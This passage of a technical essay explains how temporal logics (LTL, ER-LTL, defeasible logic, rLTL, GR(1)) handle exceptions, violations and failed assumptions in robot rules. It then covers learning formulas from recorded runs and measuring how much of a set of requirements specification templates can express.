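Tests on the real robot can reveal errors this large, but they can't confirm that a risk is very small. Ma and colleagues' four-legged robot completed all 50 runs of each of two tasks, which gives 95% confidence only that the risk of failure on each task is below about 6%. Estimating conditional value at risk takes even more data than the 3,000 or so deliveries needed to confirm the contact rule, since 10,000 deliveries contain only ten in the worst 0.1%. The recordings also have to come from the conditions in which the robot will work, since even 10,000 deliveries at night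 contain little information about how close visitors come at midday.

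## Writing rules that have exceptions

Suppose the staff first told the robot to stay out of the quiet corridor at night, G(night → ¬corridor), and remembered the alarm a week later. They can't make an exception for it by adding another formula. If φ is the original rule and χ is the added formula, a run satisfies φ ∧ χ only if it satisfies φ, so every run that violates φ also violates φ ∧ χ. This property is called monotonicity. Baral and Zhao (2008), in *Non-monotonic Temporal Logics that Facilitate Elaboration Tolerant Revision of Goals*, give it as the reason LTL goals are hard to revise.

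Adding "the robot may enter during an alarm" has no effect, because a permission doesn't rule out any runs, so as a formula it is true of every run. If the staff add G(alarm → corridor) instead, no run with an alarm at night can satisfy both formulas. STL and LTLf have the same limitation. Scoring runs by ordinary robustness doesn't remove it, because joining another formula with "and" can never raise a run's score.

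The staff therefore have to edit the original formula:

G((night ∧ ¬alarm) → ¬corridor)

Some alarms are only drills, and the staff want the robot to stay out during those. They can add this rule without editing anything, because it forbids something: G((night ∧ alarm ∧ drill) → ¬corridor). Merging the two formulas gives

G((night ∧ (¬alarm ∨ drill)) → ¬corridor)

If they later decide that the robot should take part in the annual fire drill, they have to edit again.

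### Listing the exceptions in advance

LTL can express a rule with any finite list of known exceptions, as long as it can describe each one. If e₁ to eₙ describe the exceptions, the corridor rule becomes G((night ∧ ¬e₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬eₙ) → ¬corridor). Engineers still work this way. *Context-Triggered Robust MPC for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) uses plain LTL with propositions for the requested mode and for whether a door is open, so the robot's task can depend on both.

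But somebody has to find and edit the old formula each time. Baral and Zhao have in mind rescue robots, whose supervisors learn about the situation gradually and may have to revise their instructions often. Withdrawing an instruction and writing a new one takes time, and the robot may already have started to act on the old one.

Exceptions can also interact with other rules. Suppose the only way into the corridor is through a fire door, and another formula forbids the robot from opening fire doors at night. The alarm exception then has no effect, because it lifts only the ban on the corridor. To find such problems, someone has to check each new exception against the whole specification.

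Finally, the formula allows only the exceptions that someone thought to include. If a patient collapses in the corridor and nobody has set off the alarm, the formula forbids the robot to enter, even if the robot is carrying the blood that the patient needs.

### Defeasible logic

Defeasible logic lets one rule override another without changing either rule. A defeasible theory consists of facts, rules and a priority order among the rules. Maher's *Propositional Defeasible Logic has Linear Complexity* distinguishes strict rules, such as "emus are birds", from defeasible rules, such as "birds typically fly", which contrary evidence can defeat. If two defeasible rules support opposite conclusions, the one with higher priority wins. If neither has priority, neither conclusion follows.

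Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2015), in *The Rationale behind the Concept of Goal*, use the example of Alice, who is planning her Saturday:

- On a Saturday, Alice visits John. If she can't, she visits her parents, and if she can't do that either, she watches a film at home.
- If John is sick, she doesn't visit him, but if she does, she keeps the visit short.
- If John is away, she can't visit him.

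It is Saturday and John is sick, so the Saturday rule and the sickness rule conflict. Alice hasn't seen John for a long time and visited her parents recently, so she gives the Saturday rule priority. Her goals are to visit John and to keep the visit short. A new fact can change her plan without anyone rewriting a rule. If John is away because he is in hospital for rehabilitation, Alice would still prefer to see him, but she intends to visit her parents instead.

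The corridor rule also takes three lines:

- At night, the robot must stay out of the corridor.
- An alarm blocks the conclusion that the robot must stay out.
- At night during a drill, the robot must stay out. This rule has priority over the alarm rule.

Maher calls a rule like the one about alarms a *defeater*. It can block a conclusion but can't establish one, which suits a permission. A program can conclude that the robot must stay out only if an applicable rule supports that conclusion and a higher-priority supporting rule overrides each applicable rule against it. The conclusion follows on an ordinary night. It doesn't follow during an alarm, because nothing outranks the defeater, but it follows again during a drill. Di Florio, Governatori and colleagues (2023), in *Stable Normative Explanations*, treat the absence of an obligation as permission to do the opposite, so the robot may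 enter during a real alarm.

Maher proves that a program can derive all the conclusions of such a theory in time proportional to the theory's size. In most other logics that allow exceptions, the same task is intractable. Governatori and colleagues also obtain linear time for their version, which adds desires, intentions and obligations.

Determining whether a conclusion would survive new facts is much harder. In an example from Di Florio and colleagues, a licence permits a person to offer credit, but insolvency leads to a ban. Proof of insolvency could remove the permission, whereas no further fact could lift the ban. Deciding whether an explanation is stable in this sense is co-NP-complete, so the known algorithms can take exponential time. The robot's permission to enter during an alarm is also unstable, since the alarm may turn out to be a drill.

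*LOGicalThought* (2025) uses a language model to write defeasible rules from text such as contracts and to state which rules override others. This could save staff some drafting, but they would still need to check the overrides.

Defeasible rules of this kind describe a single situation rather than a sequence of states. A robot could apply them in every state to determine whether the proposition "must stay out" is true, and then obey G(must stay out → ¬corridor). That is enough for the corridor, but not for an exception to one step of a longer task, such as fetching a sample and then coming back.

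### Temporal logics with exceptions

Baral and Zhao designed two extensions of LTL that can handle such exceptions. The earlier one, N-LTL, comes from Baral and Zhao, in *Non-monotonic Temporal Logics for Goal Specification*. A label in square brackets marks a part of a formula that may have exceptions, as in

G [r](night → ¬corridor)

Adding the rule "r : alarm" turns this into G((night → ¬corridor) ∨ alarm), which is equivalent to the formula the staff got by editing.

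The drill causes trouble because nobody marked "alarm" as open to change. If the staff had written "r : s alarm", they could now add "s : alarm ∧ ¬drill", because double brackets let a later rule replace what follows them. Single brackets wouldn't have helped, because they only let later rules widen the exception. The staff would therefore have had to predict both where an exception would arise and what kind it would be. In *A Non-Monotonic Goal Specification Language for Planning with Preferences*, Son, Pontelli and Baral call the need to choose the kind in advance a weakness of N-LTL.

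#### The corridor rule in ER-LTL

Baral and Zhao's later logic, ER-LTL (for "exceptions and revisions"), avoids that choice. Its rules have the form

h : [r](f₁ ⤳ f₂)

which means that normally, if f₁ is true, f₂ must be true as well. Exceptions to this rule begin with the label r. The label h shows what the rule is itself an exception to, and the special label g marks an original goal. The corridor rule becomes

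- g : [r₀](true ⤳ G [r₁](night ⤳ ¬corridor))
- r₁ : [r₂](alarm ⤳ true)
- r₂ : [r₃](drill ⤳ ¬corridor)

The staff can add these lines in order, as they think of them. The alarm line requires only "true", so it demands nothing.

A program translates the rules into LTL, starting with the exceptions that have no exceptions of their own. The drill line splits the alarm line into two cases: an alarm without a drill demands nothing, and an alarm with a drill demands ¬corridor. These cases then split the original ban in the same way:

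| Lines so far | Equivalent LTL formula |
|---|---|
| Ban | G(night → ¬corridor) |
| Ban and alarm | G((night ∧ ¬alarm) → ¬corridor) |
| Ban, alarm and drill | G((night ∧ (¬alarm ∨ drill)) → ¬corridor) |

Baral and Zhao prove that every ER-LTL program translates into LTL, provided that no label depends on itself. ER-LTL therefore expresses nothing that LTL can't, and existing LTL planners can use the translated program. The translation replaces editing that the staff would otherwise do by hand.

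Baral and Zhao call an exception *strong* if it requires something instead of only lifting a ban. Writing "alarm ⤳ corridor" in the second line would require the robot to be in the corridor at every moment of every alarm at night, even if it was in the basement when the alarm began. Staff who say "unless an alarm sounds" almost certainly want the weak version.

#### Where ER-LTL can go wrong

The position of a label matters. Suppose the staff had put no label inside "always" and had written the ban as

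g : [r₁](true ⤳ G(night → ¬corridor))

The exception r₁ : [r₂](F alarm ⤳ true) then applies to the whole run. The resulting formula is F alarm ∨ G(night → ¬corridor), so a robot that has spent the night in the corridor still satisfies it if an alarm goes off at six in the morning.

Two exceptions to the same rule can also contradict each other. If a fire alarm requires an open door and a security alarm requires a closed one, no run in which both alarms sound at once satisfies the translated formula. In defeasible logic, neither conclusion would follow, so the robot would at least not be required to do something impossible. In both logics, somebody has to decide which alarm takes precedence.

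Adding to a goal is also not always simpler than rewriting it. In Baral and Zhao's main example, John asks a robot to fetch coffee and come back, F(coffee ∧ F back). He then remembers that the coffee machine may be broken, in which case he would accept tea. His original rule has no label on "coffee", so he must first add a rule that repeats the entire goal with such a label, which amounts to a rewrite. The label makes later changes easier. He can then add the exception about tea, and when he hears that a new machine may have arrived, he can restore the coffee with one short line.

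The robot may have done part of the task by the time a revision arrives. *Representing and Reasoning about Goals and Policies of Agents* (Zhao, 2010) therefore also describes how to update an ER-LTL goal as the robot acts, so that the revision applies to the rest of the task.

Son and colleagues put temporal formulas inside default logic, which draws a conclusion unless something known contradicts an assumption. In one example, a robot should hold an object whenever the robot is at location 2, assuming that the object is never defective. If the available information implies a defect, the rule no longer applies. Exceptions here depend on what the planner knows, rather than on what happens during the run as in ER-LTL. A robot that discovers a defect halfway through would therefore need a new plan.

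All of these logics make it easier to add an exception once somebody has thought of it. If nobody has thought of an exception for the patient who collapses in the corridor, these logics handle that case no better than plain LTL does.

### Rules for after a violation

The staff might also want to limit the damage when the robot breaks a rule: "never enter the corridor, but if you do enter, leave at once". The obvious formula is

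G ¬corridor ∧ G(corridor → X ¬corridor)

The second half, the instruction to leave the corridor, has no effect. A run that satisfies G ¬corridor never makes "corridor" true, so it satisfies that instruction automatically. A robot that enters by mistake has already violated the formula, and the violation is the same whether it leaves after one minute or stays until morning.

Legal theorists and philosophers call such an instruction a contrary-to-duty obligation. Roderick Chisholm discussed the problem in a 1963 paper, and planning researchers are taking an interest in it. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026) cites Chisholm alongside work on defeasible logic and on LTL planners for robots.

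Treating the violation as an exception in ER-LTL causes the opposite problem. Suppose the staff add

r₁ : [r₂](corridor ⤳ X ¬corridor)

to the original ban. The translation then applies the ban only when the robot is not in the corridor, where the robot obeys it anyway. What remains is G((night ∧ corridor) → X ¬corridor), which lets the robot enter as often as it likes as long as it leaves each time. Joining the rules with "and" makes the instruction to leave redundant, while making one an exception to the other removes the ban.

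Governatori and colleagues keep both parts by writing them as a chain, in which each later obligation applies only when the person has violated the one before it. In their example, a driver must not cause damage. A driver who does must pay compensation, and one who doesn't pay faces foreclosure. Alice's rule about a sick friend has the same form. She should stay away, but if she visits, the visit must be short.

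A planner can treat such a chain as a strict priority order, with "never enter" above "always leave at once". This order is still coarse. If each state lasts a minute, twenty one-minute visits satisfy "always leave at once", but a single two-minute visit doesn't. Staff who care about the total time would need to count it.

### When an assumption fails

A similar problem arises when a formula makes the robot's duty depend on its surroundings. Suppose the staff accept that the robot can keep to its schedule only if the lift works, and write

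G lift → G on_schedule

If the lift fails for one second, the assumption "the lift always works" is false, so the whole formula is true. The robot could then ignore its task for the rest of the day without violating the formula. If the robot can stop the lift itself, it can satisfy the formula by doing so.

*Robust Linear Temporal Logic* (Tabuada and Neider, 2015) introduces robust LTL (rLTL), designed so that a small failure of the assumption excuses only a small failure of the robot. It has the same formulas as LTL but five truth values. The value of "always p" is four digits that show, in order, whether G p, F G p, G F p and F p are true in ordinary LTL. For example, 0111 means that p isn't always true but is true forever from some point on.

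The values run from 1111 for true down to 0000 for the worst failure. An implication is fully true if its right side has at least as high a value as its left side. For the lift, this gives:

| When the lift works | Value of G lift | What the robot must achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 1111 | Always on schedule |
| At all but finitely many moments | 0111 | On schedule at all but finitely many moments |
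| Infinitely often, but it also fails infinitely often | 0011 | On schedule infinitely often |
| At least once, but only finitely often | 0001 | On schedule at least once |
| Never | 0000 | Nothing |

The robot in the cupboard now fails. The lift broke down for only one second, so the robot may fall behind schedule for a while but must eventually get back on schedule and stay there.

If the right side of an implication has a lower value than the left, the implication takes the value of the right side. Suppose the lift always works and the robot is late at a few moments. The formula then has the value 0111, which shows how much of the guarantee still holds.

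Unlike several earlier methods, rLTL doesn't require anyone to choose costs or error measures. It is also no more expressive than LTL, since four LTL formulas can reproduce the four digits. Those formulas can be exponentially long, so Tabuada and Neider build automata directly from the rLTL formula. For a formula with k parts, the automaton's size grows roughly as k·5ᵏ, compared with k·2ᵏ for LTL. With ten parts, this gives upper estimates of about 98 million states for rLTL and about 10,000 for LTL.

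The five values are better suited to systems that run forever than to tasks that end, such as deliveries. On a run that ends, the middle two digits both depend only on the last state. A lift that was broken for nine minutes out of ten and then repaired would therefore get 0111, the same value as a lift that failed for one second at the start. A robot that was on schedule until the final second would get only 0001.

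For a delivery, it may be better to state the assumption moment by moment, as G(lift → on_schedule), so that a lift failure excuses the robot only while it lasts. But this version requires the robot to be back on schedule the instant the lift restarts, so the staff would probably want to add a grace period.

Another option is to keep the goal as it is and describe the surroundings twice. In *Synthesizing strategies under expected and exceptional environment behaviors*, Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues (2020) use one LTL description of what normally happens and another that adds exceptional events. Their algorithm finds a strategy that guarantees the goal in normal conditions and makes a best effort in exceptional ones. They prove that the two aims don't conflict, so a robot that prepares for a broken lift keeps its guarantee when the lift works. Somebody still has to describe the exceptional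 events in advance.

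## Choosing the formulas a learner may consider

Staff who would struggle to write these rules can still say which recorded deliveries were acceptable. A program can then search for a formula that every accepted run satisfies and every rejected run violates. Researchers call this *passive learning* because the program doesn't choose the runs. The program can't try every formula, so somebody has to choose its hypothesis class, the set of formulas it may return. If no formula in that class expresses the staff's intention, the program can't learn it, however many recordings it gets.

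### Why fitting the examples is not enough

Neider and Roy (2025) explain in their survey *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* that a formula that fits the examples almost always exists but is usually useless. If an accepted run and a rejected one first differ in their fourth state, where only the accepted run contains "hall", the formula XXX hall separates them. Joining such formulas with "and", one for each rejected run, gives a formula that is true of the accepted run and false of all the rejected ones. Joining the results for all the accepted runs with "or" gives a formula that fits the whole collection. But this formula only lists the examples, so it can't sensibly classify a new delivery.

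The usual remedy is to look for the smallest formula that fits, but this may be too small. *Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces* (Kouteili, Fishell and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer who wants G(a → F b) and gets a ∨ ¬b, which restricts only the first state. If the staff supply demonstrations but no rejected runs, the smallest formula is "true", which accepts everything. One method in the survey therefore sets a size limit and looks for a formula that fits the demonstrations, such that no stricter formula within the limit also fits them. Without the limit, the strictest formula would accept only the demonstrations.

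Some labels may also be wrong. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (2026) looks for the smallest formula that misclassifies less than a chosen fraction of the runs. This tolerance can leave a rare exception out of the learned formula. If the robot enters the quiet corridor during an alarm in 5% of the recordings and the tolerance is 10%, the plain ban G(night → ¬corridor) is within the tolerance, and the learner chooses it over the rule with the exception because it is shorter.

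### Why the search is slow

Finding the smallest formula is hard even in simple fragments of LTLf. In *Learning temporal formulas from examples is hard*, Mascle, Fijalkow and Lagarde (2023) study every fragment that uses some of F, G, X, ∧ and ∨, without negation or "until". Deciding whether any formula of a given size fits the examples is NP-complete if the fragment contains X with ∧, X with ∨, F with ∧, or G with ∨. All known algorithms for such problems take exponential time in the worst case.

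The largest fragments without any of these pairs are {F, G, X}, {F, ∨}, {G, ∧} and {∧, ∨}. For a fixed set of propositions, learning a formula in any of them takes polynomial time, but none contains the formula F lab ∧ F pharmacy, which describes the errand with two stops.

If the number of propositions can grow, {F, ∨} becomes hard too. Suppose each accepted run passes some of the hospital's checkpoints and the only rejected run passes none. The formula F(c₁ ∨ … ∨ cₖ) fits if every accepted run passes at least one of the checkpoints c₁ to cₖ. Mascle and colleagues show that no other kind of formula is shorter, so the learner has to find the smallest set of checkpoints that includes at least one from every accepted run. This is the hitting set problem, which is NP-complete.

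In *The Complexity of Learning Temporal Properties*, Bordais, Neider and Roy (2024) allow "until" in formulas and trace the difficulty of learning to operators that join two formulas. Learning LTL is NP-complete if a formula can contain any number of these operators, and takes polynomial time if their number is fixed in advance. But a formula with three of these operators can mention at most four propositions.

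A program that tries formulas in order of size also needs a limit at which to stop, and *A framework for computing upper bounds in passive learning settings* provides one. If two parts of a formula are true in exactly the same recorded states, the program can replace the larger part with the smaller, so the smallest fitting formula has no more distinct parts than there are ways to mark the recorded states true or false. For 100 states the limit is 2¹⁰⁰ parts, so in practice the program runs out of time before reaching it.

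### A bound on size and nesting

The most direct restriction keeps all the operators and limits the formula's size. Roy and Huang use the grammar

φ ::= p | ¬p | X φ | F φ | G φ | φ U φ | φ ∧ φ | φ ∨ φ | φ → φ

with at most n symbols, where ¬p counts as one, and at most d temporal operators nested inside one another. In their experiments n was at most 8 and d was 2 or 3, which still left up to 5.1 million candidates.

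With n = 8, the class excludes every formula for "visit all five wards". Such a formula must mention each ward, because skipping an unmentioned ward would not change the formula's truth value. Joining five propositions takes at least four operators, so the formula needs at least nine symbols.

Size limits from different tools aren't always comparable. Neider and Roy count a repeated subformula only once, so (p U G q) ∨ X G q has size 6 by their measure, but size 8 if every occurrence of an operator or variable is counted.

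Bolt, the current fast learner for ordinary processors, avoids part of this limit. Bathie, Fijalkow and colleagues (2025) found in *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover* that exhaustive search can't go much beyond size 8. Bolt therefore tries all formulas up to about that size and then joins them using only ∧ and ∨. It can build the rule about five wards this way, but joining formulas doesn't add nesting. By the counting result that Laroussinie and colleagues cite, a limit of eight trips per charge needs at least eight nested operators, but a formula of size 8 has at most seven.

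If Bolt finds no good combination, it splits the examples into smaller groups and solves each separately. In the worst case, it ends up with one small formula for each pair of an accepted and a rejected run, which is close to listing the examples.

### Directed formulas

Raha, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *A Scalable Anytime Algorithm for Learning Fragments of Linear Temporal Logic*, start from formulas that describe events in a fixed order:

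φ ::= Xⁿ s | F Xⁿ s | Xⁿ(s ∧ φ) | F Xⁿ(s ∧ φ)

Here, s is a proposition, a negated proposition, or several of these joined by "and", and Xⁿ means n "next" operators in a row. For example, F(office ∧ F X container) requires the robot to visit the office and later the container. The learning tool, Scarlet, also uses negations of such formulas and combines both kinds with ∧ and ∨. In principle, it can fit any examples that can be separated by a formula that doesn't use "until" or nest F and G inside each other.

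This class excludes "every call is eventually answered", or G(call → F answer). A directed formula only requires certain states to occur, so adding states to the end of a run can make the formula true but never false. Its negation can only go from true to false. Each part of a combination therefore changes its truth value at most once as a run grows, so a combination of m parts changes at most m times. But on the run {call}, {answer}, {call}, {answer} and so on, the rule is false after every call and true after every answer, so it changes at every step.

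The hospital's main rule, that a delivery must follow every pickup, has the same form. Its ten-minute deadline doesn't help, because alternating pickups and deliveries also change the verdict at every step.

### "Always", "eventually" and "order" clauses

In *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2019) restrict the learner to clauses of three kinds, joined by "and":

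- G τ, where τ is a proposition from a given list
- π → F ω, which requires the robot to complete subtask ω if condition π is true at the start
- π₁ → (¬ω₂ U ω₁), which requires the robot to complete ω₁ before ω₂ if condition π₁ is true at the start

The learner only decides which clauses to include. It estimates how probable each formula is, given the demonstrations, and favours formulas with more clauses. Each demonstration that satisfies an extra clause doubles the weight of evidence for including it, so ten demonstrations multiply that weight by 1,024, before the learner takes its initial assumptions into account. This doubling keeps the learner from returning the formula "true", but it favours a coincidence that all ten demonstrations share as strongly as a real rule.

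The template cannot express "go by the lift or by the ramp". Take three runs that are identical except that the robot uses the lift in the first, the ramp in the second and neither in the third. All three start before the robot reaches the lift or the ramp. A formula for this intention must accept the first two runs, so each of its clauses must be true of both. No clause can then require the lift or require the ramp, because each is missing from one of those runs. Any clause that forbids or delays using the lift or the ramp, and is true of the first two runs, is also true of the third, which uses neither. The third run therefore satisfies every clause, and the formula wrongly accepts it.

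An engineer can fix this before learning starts by adding a proposition "step-free", which is true in the lift and on the ramp. The formula F step-free then expresses the intention.

The learner's assumptions about order exclude further formulas. Shah and colleagues offer three options: one complete sequence of subtasks, several separate sequences, or a set of trees in which each subtask comes before everything below it. None allows "collect the sample and the request form, in either order, before going to the laboratory". Even in a tree, each subtask has at most one subtask directly above it, so any two that come before the laboratory must also have a fixed order between them.

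### The GR(1) form

GR(1), short for "generalised reactivity of rank 1", separates what a system may assume about its surroundings from what it must do:

(a₀ ∧ G a ∧ G F a₁ ∧ … ∧ G F aₘ) → (r₀ ∧ G r ∧ G F r₁ ∧ … ∧ G F rₖ)

The letters stand for formulas without temporal operators, except that a and r may compare a state with the next one. In the version that Kouteili and colleagues use, a₁ to aₘ can mention only the surroundings, and r₁ to rₖ only the system. Runs are infinite.

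The form cannot express "end up at the charger and stay there", or F G charger. The left side must be true of all runs in which the surroundings never change and only the robot's presence at the charger varies. If the surroundings made it false, the formula would be true of every such run. If the robot could make it false, the formula would be true even of a run in which the robot did so and then left the charger for good.

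The right side therefore has to express the intention. A successful robot may arrive and leave any finite number of times before it settles, so r₀ and r must allow staying, arriving and leaving. A robot that stays at the charger forever also succeeds, so r₁ to rₖ must all be true at the charger. But then a robot that keeps arriving and leaving forever also satisfies the right side, although it never settles.

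The nearest rule in GR(1) form requires the robot to visit the charger again and again and never to leave once it is there. This forbids a short recharge mid-shift.

### Formulas with blanks

Staff may already know the general form of a rule but not its details. Neider and Roy distinguish templates, whose blanks stand for propositions, from sketches, whose blanks can also stand for operators or whole subformulas. The hypothesis class is the set of formulas you can get by filling in the blanks.

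If its blanks contain no temporal operators, the common template G(? → F ?) cannot express the rule "deliver after every pickup, with no second pickup in between". The staff accept the run {pickup}, {deliver} and reject {pickup}, {pickup}, {deliver}, which is the same run with one state repeated. Repeating a state never changes the truth value of such a formula, so no choice of propositions separates the two runs. A sketch that drops the fixed F and lets the second blank hold a whole subformula would allow Roy and Huang's formula for this rule, G(pickup → X(¬pickup U deliver)).

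### Every class is yes-or-no

None of these classes can express a preference, a risk level or a rule that later information can override. Their formulas only accept or reject single runs. A learner could return the corridor rule with its exceptions written out, but not the labels that show where ER-LTL allows later exceptions. Two sets of rules with different labels can translate into the same LTL formula, in which case no recordings can distinguish them.

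Some learners assign probabilities to formulas, and these can be mistaken for degrees of preference. *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (Shah, Wadhwania and Shah, 2020) uses the same three kinds of clause and assigns each candidate formula a probability, which the robot updates from demonstrations and from a teacher's yes-or-no verdicts. In the paper's dinner-table example, the robot gives a probability of 0.3 to a formula that requires the plate before the bowl. This number measures the robot's uncertainty about the rule, not how strongly the teacher prefers to see the plate first.

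Learning degrees requires a different class, such as WSTL for preferences or PLTL for levels of risk.

### What each restriction buys

| Restriction | Search | Examples | Reading the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size and nesting | Exhaustive search stalls near size 8 | A finite number is always enough | Short, but operators can nest in unfamiliar ways |
| Directed formulas and combinations | Reliable up to about size 15 | Sometimes no finite number is enough | Each part describes a sequence |
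| "Always", "eventually" and "order" | Can check each clause separately | Can use accepted runs alone | One clause at a time |
| GR(1) | Fast with a purpose-built program | Accepted and rejected infinite runs | Duties separate from assumptions |
| Blanks for propositions | One check per filling | Few, if there are few fillings | General form known in advance |

A template with two blanks and 20 propositions has only 400 fillings, so a program can try them all. The template of Shah and colleagues contains many formulas, but searching it also takes little computation. With five subtasks and five candidates for "always", there are at most 30 clauses, which can form up to about a billion combinations. A program can find the strictest combination that fits the demonstrations by keeping every clause that all the demonstrations satisfy. The hardness results don't apply to this search because they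 concern finding the smallest formula.

For larger classes of formulas, speed depends heavily on the algorithm. Bathie and colleagues gave Scarlet and Bolt 60 seconds for each of 15,595 learning tasks. Scarlet solved 11,468 and Bolt solved 14,374. An earlier algorithm for graphics processors could not handle runs of 64 or more states, but it solved somewhat more of the tasks it could handle than Bolt did.

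Restricting the formulas can even slow a learner down if its search doesn't use the restriction. Kouteili and colleagues tested ATLAS, a general learner that accepts extra constraints, on 60 GR(1) benchmarks. It solved 33 without the GR(1) constraint and only 22 with a simplified version of it. Their own learner, GR1MINE, is built around the GR(1) form and solved all 60 in about ten minutes total. Each program had three minutes per benchmark.

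The GR(1) form also helps after learning. Every formula that GR1MINE returned in the tests could be satisfied by some controller. Without the constraint, ATLAS returned a formula for one benchmark that amounted to "a request eventually arrives from sender 16". This formula separated the examples, but no controller can make a sender issue a request.

The number of examples a learner needs depends on which formulas the examples have to rule out. Suppose the longest recording has 500 states. No recording can then distinguish "deliver eventually" from "deliver within 500 states", and with longer recordings the same problem arises at a longer deadline. *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples* (ten Cate, Fisman and Ohayon, 2026) shows that in most fragments of LTLf, some formulas can't be identified by any finite set of examples. The paper proposes *schematic examples*, such as "any number of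 empty states, then a delivery", which let a person show in one example that the length of the wait doesn't matter.

A size limit also solves this problem by leaving only finitely many formulas. Roy and Huang's learner chooses runs that distinguish the remaining candidates and asks for their labels. When it compared all the candidates, it identified every target in their tests. It needed an average of 6.2 labels beyond the ten initial runs when it could choose any run, and 2.5 when it could choose only runs possible in a given environment. But a simulated teacher gave the labels, and the researchers set the size limit at one more than the target's true size, which a real user wouldn't know.

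A person can also test the learned formula on fresh runs. If it agrees with the staff on all of 300 randomly chosen runs, the person can be 95% confident that it is wrong on at most about 1% of runs of that kind. This holds for any hypothesis class, although the formula may still get a rare exception wrong.

A template can also guide a search without limiting it. In Roy and Huang's delivery example, the learner needed 20 labelled runs without a hint. When the user added that every pickup must lead to a delivery, the learner searched the formulas consistent with that hint first and needed 16 runs. If the hint is wrong, the learner may stop at a wrong formula that fits the runs. It avoids this risk if it uses hints only to decide which candidates to compare first, because a wrong hint then removes no formulas from the class.

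## Measuring how many requirements a set of templates covers

Staff considering a template for a learner will want to know what share of their requirements it can express. Researchers call this share *coverage*, and several published figures are above 90%.

Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, show how coverage limits a program that translates English instructions into LTL. They define the program's accuracy as the probability that its output is equivalent to the formula the user intended. If the program can't output any equivalent formula, it is certain to be wrong, so

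accuracy = coverage × accuracy on covered requirements ≤ coverage

The same bound applies to a program that learns formulas from recordings. If its template covers 90% of the hospital's requirements and the program learns 80% of those correctly, it learns 72% of all the requirements correctly. More recordings could raise this to at most 90%.

### High coverage with lower accuracy

Schön and colleagues tested their translator on 678 pairs of instructions and formulas from *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025), another translation system. The instructions are for a robot that visits numbered places, moves objects and takes photos. The translator answers a fixed list of questions about each instruction, such as whether it forbids a place and which one, and uses the answers to fill in eight patterns. These patterns can produce equivalents of 674 of the 678 formulas, a coverage of 99.4%. One of the four exceptions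 forbids picking up bottle 2 at house 4.

The translator got 80.0% of the instructions right and made about 136 errors. Missing patterns caused only four of them, and missing propositions caused a few more. A hand-written rule picks the propositions out of each instruction, and for 1.8% of the pairs it missed at least one that the formula needs, because of typos and inconsistent names. The translator could still have produced the right formula for about 98% of the instructions, so most of the errors came from choosing the wrong one.

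The researchers designed the patterns after inspecting the reference formulas, which probably inflated the 99.4% coverage only slightly. They kept 452 of the pairs out of all design decisions, and even if all four uncovered pairs are among those, the patterns still cover 99.1% of them. But the held-out pairs describe the same robot as the rest, so they are weak evidence about coverage for other robots.

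In a second test, the researchers defined eleven families of commands for a mine rover and generated every test command from them, so coverage was complete. Accuracy was 95.4%. A third test used nested formulas that no fixed list of patterns would cover. For this test, the researchers built a different translator, which can produce any formula up to 16 levels deep, and it got 66.3% right. Claude Opus 5.5, a large general-purpose model that isn't limited to a set of patterns, got 74.0%.

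### The largest study of robot missions

For *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (2019), Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues searched five years of papers from four leading robotics journals and conferences. They found 245 requirements in 306 papers and used them to build a catalogue that now has 22 patterns, such as "visit these places in order" and "never enter this place". Users can join patterns with "and" and "or".

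To test the catalogue, they collected 436 further requirements written in English. Two of the researchers independently tried to express each one with the patterns:

| Result | Requirements |
|---|---|
| Both chose the same patterns | 112 |
| Both found it clear but they chose different patterns | 156 |
| At least one found it ambiguous | 102 |
| At least one found it impossible to express | 66 |

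The paper counts the requirements in the first three rows as expressible, 370 of 436 (85%). For an ambiguous requirement, this means only that the patterns can express some of its possible readings. The two researchers agreed on the patterns for just 26% of the requirements. Different combinations of patterns can be equivalent, so 26% is probably too low an estimate of coverage, but 85% is a generous one.

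One of the eleven robot applications supplied 159 of the requirements, including 47 of the 66 that the templates did not cover. The templates covered 70% of the requirements in that application and 93% of the rest, so the average is a poor guide to how well they will cover a new application's requirements.

The researchers also checked 1,251 existing formulas, of which 1,216 were LTL formulas from the same applications. At first, only 424 of those 1,216 (35%) matched a pattern. The researchers then added variants of their reaction patterns, such as "respond in the next state", which matched another 442. They rewrote 155 formulas to remove past-time operators, and 129 of these then matched. They also counted 127 statements about the initial state as covered, although these contain no temporal operator and match no pattern. In total, they counted 1,154 of the 1,251 formulas (92%) as covered.

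That figure comes largely from extending the catalogue to fit the formulas and then scoring it on the same formulas. But the matching was too strict, because the researchers compared formulas by their form, and 69 of the 97 that failed could be rewritten with the patterns. Schön and colleagues avoided this problem by using software that checks whether two formulas are equivalent.

### Requirements that never reach the sample

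Of the 436 English requirements, 428 came from files for Spectra, a tool for designing robot software. Spectra accepts only GR(1) formulas, and Menghi and colleagues acknowledge that this explains which patterns were common. Engineers would have had to change or leave out any requirement that GR(1) can't express, such as "end up at the charger and stay there". Schön and colleagues include this pattern in their own library and list no counterpart for it in the 2019 catalogue, a gap that a test on Spectra files was unlikely to reveal.

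Twenty-two of the 1,251 formulas were originally in PCTL, and the researchers replaced each probability operator with "on all paths" before matching. All but one then matched. The same step would turn the hospital's limit of one touch in a thousand deliveries into a ban on ever touching anyone, yet the catalogue would be counted as covering the original limit.

The later paper *Mission Specification Patterns for Mobile Robots* (Menghi, Tsigkanos and Askarpour, 2023) directly addresses quantitative requirements. It reports that its new language can specify over 95% of those in a set of recent research papers. Software can translate 75% of the requirements the language can specify, or about 71% of the total, into a probabilistic logic for planning and checking.

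Datasets that pair sentences with formulas have a similar bias, because they leave out any sentence that nobody could write a formula for. *ConformalNL2LTL* assumes, for simplicity, that each instruction has exactly one correct formula. *DeepSTL* (2021), a system that translates English into STL, was trained on artificial examples generated from an analysis of requirements in papers that had already formalised them. The paper says this analysis may not be representative.

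Schön and colleagues' bound also assumes that every requirement has a formula, since it starts from the formula a user intended. Requirements with no formula further reduce the share a learner can get right. If 70% of a hospital's requirements have an LTL formula and a template covers 99% of those, the learner can get at most about 69% of the requirements right.

### Four coverage figures for one request

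The hospital's request shows how much these choices matter. It contains seven separate wishes, which the 2019 catalogue matches as follows:
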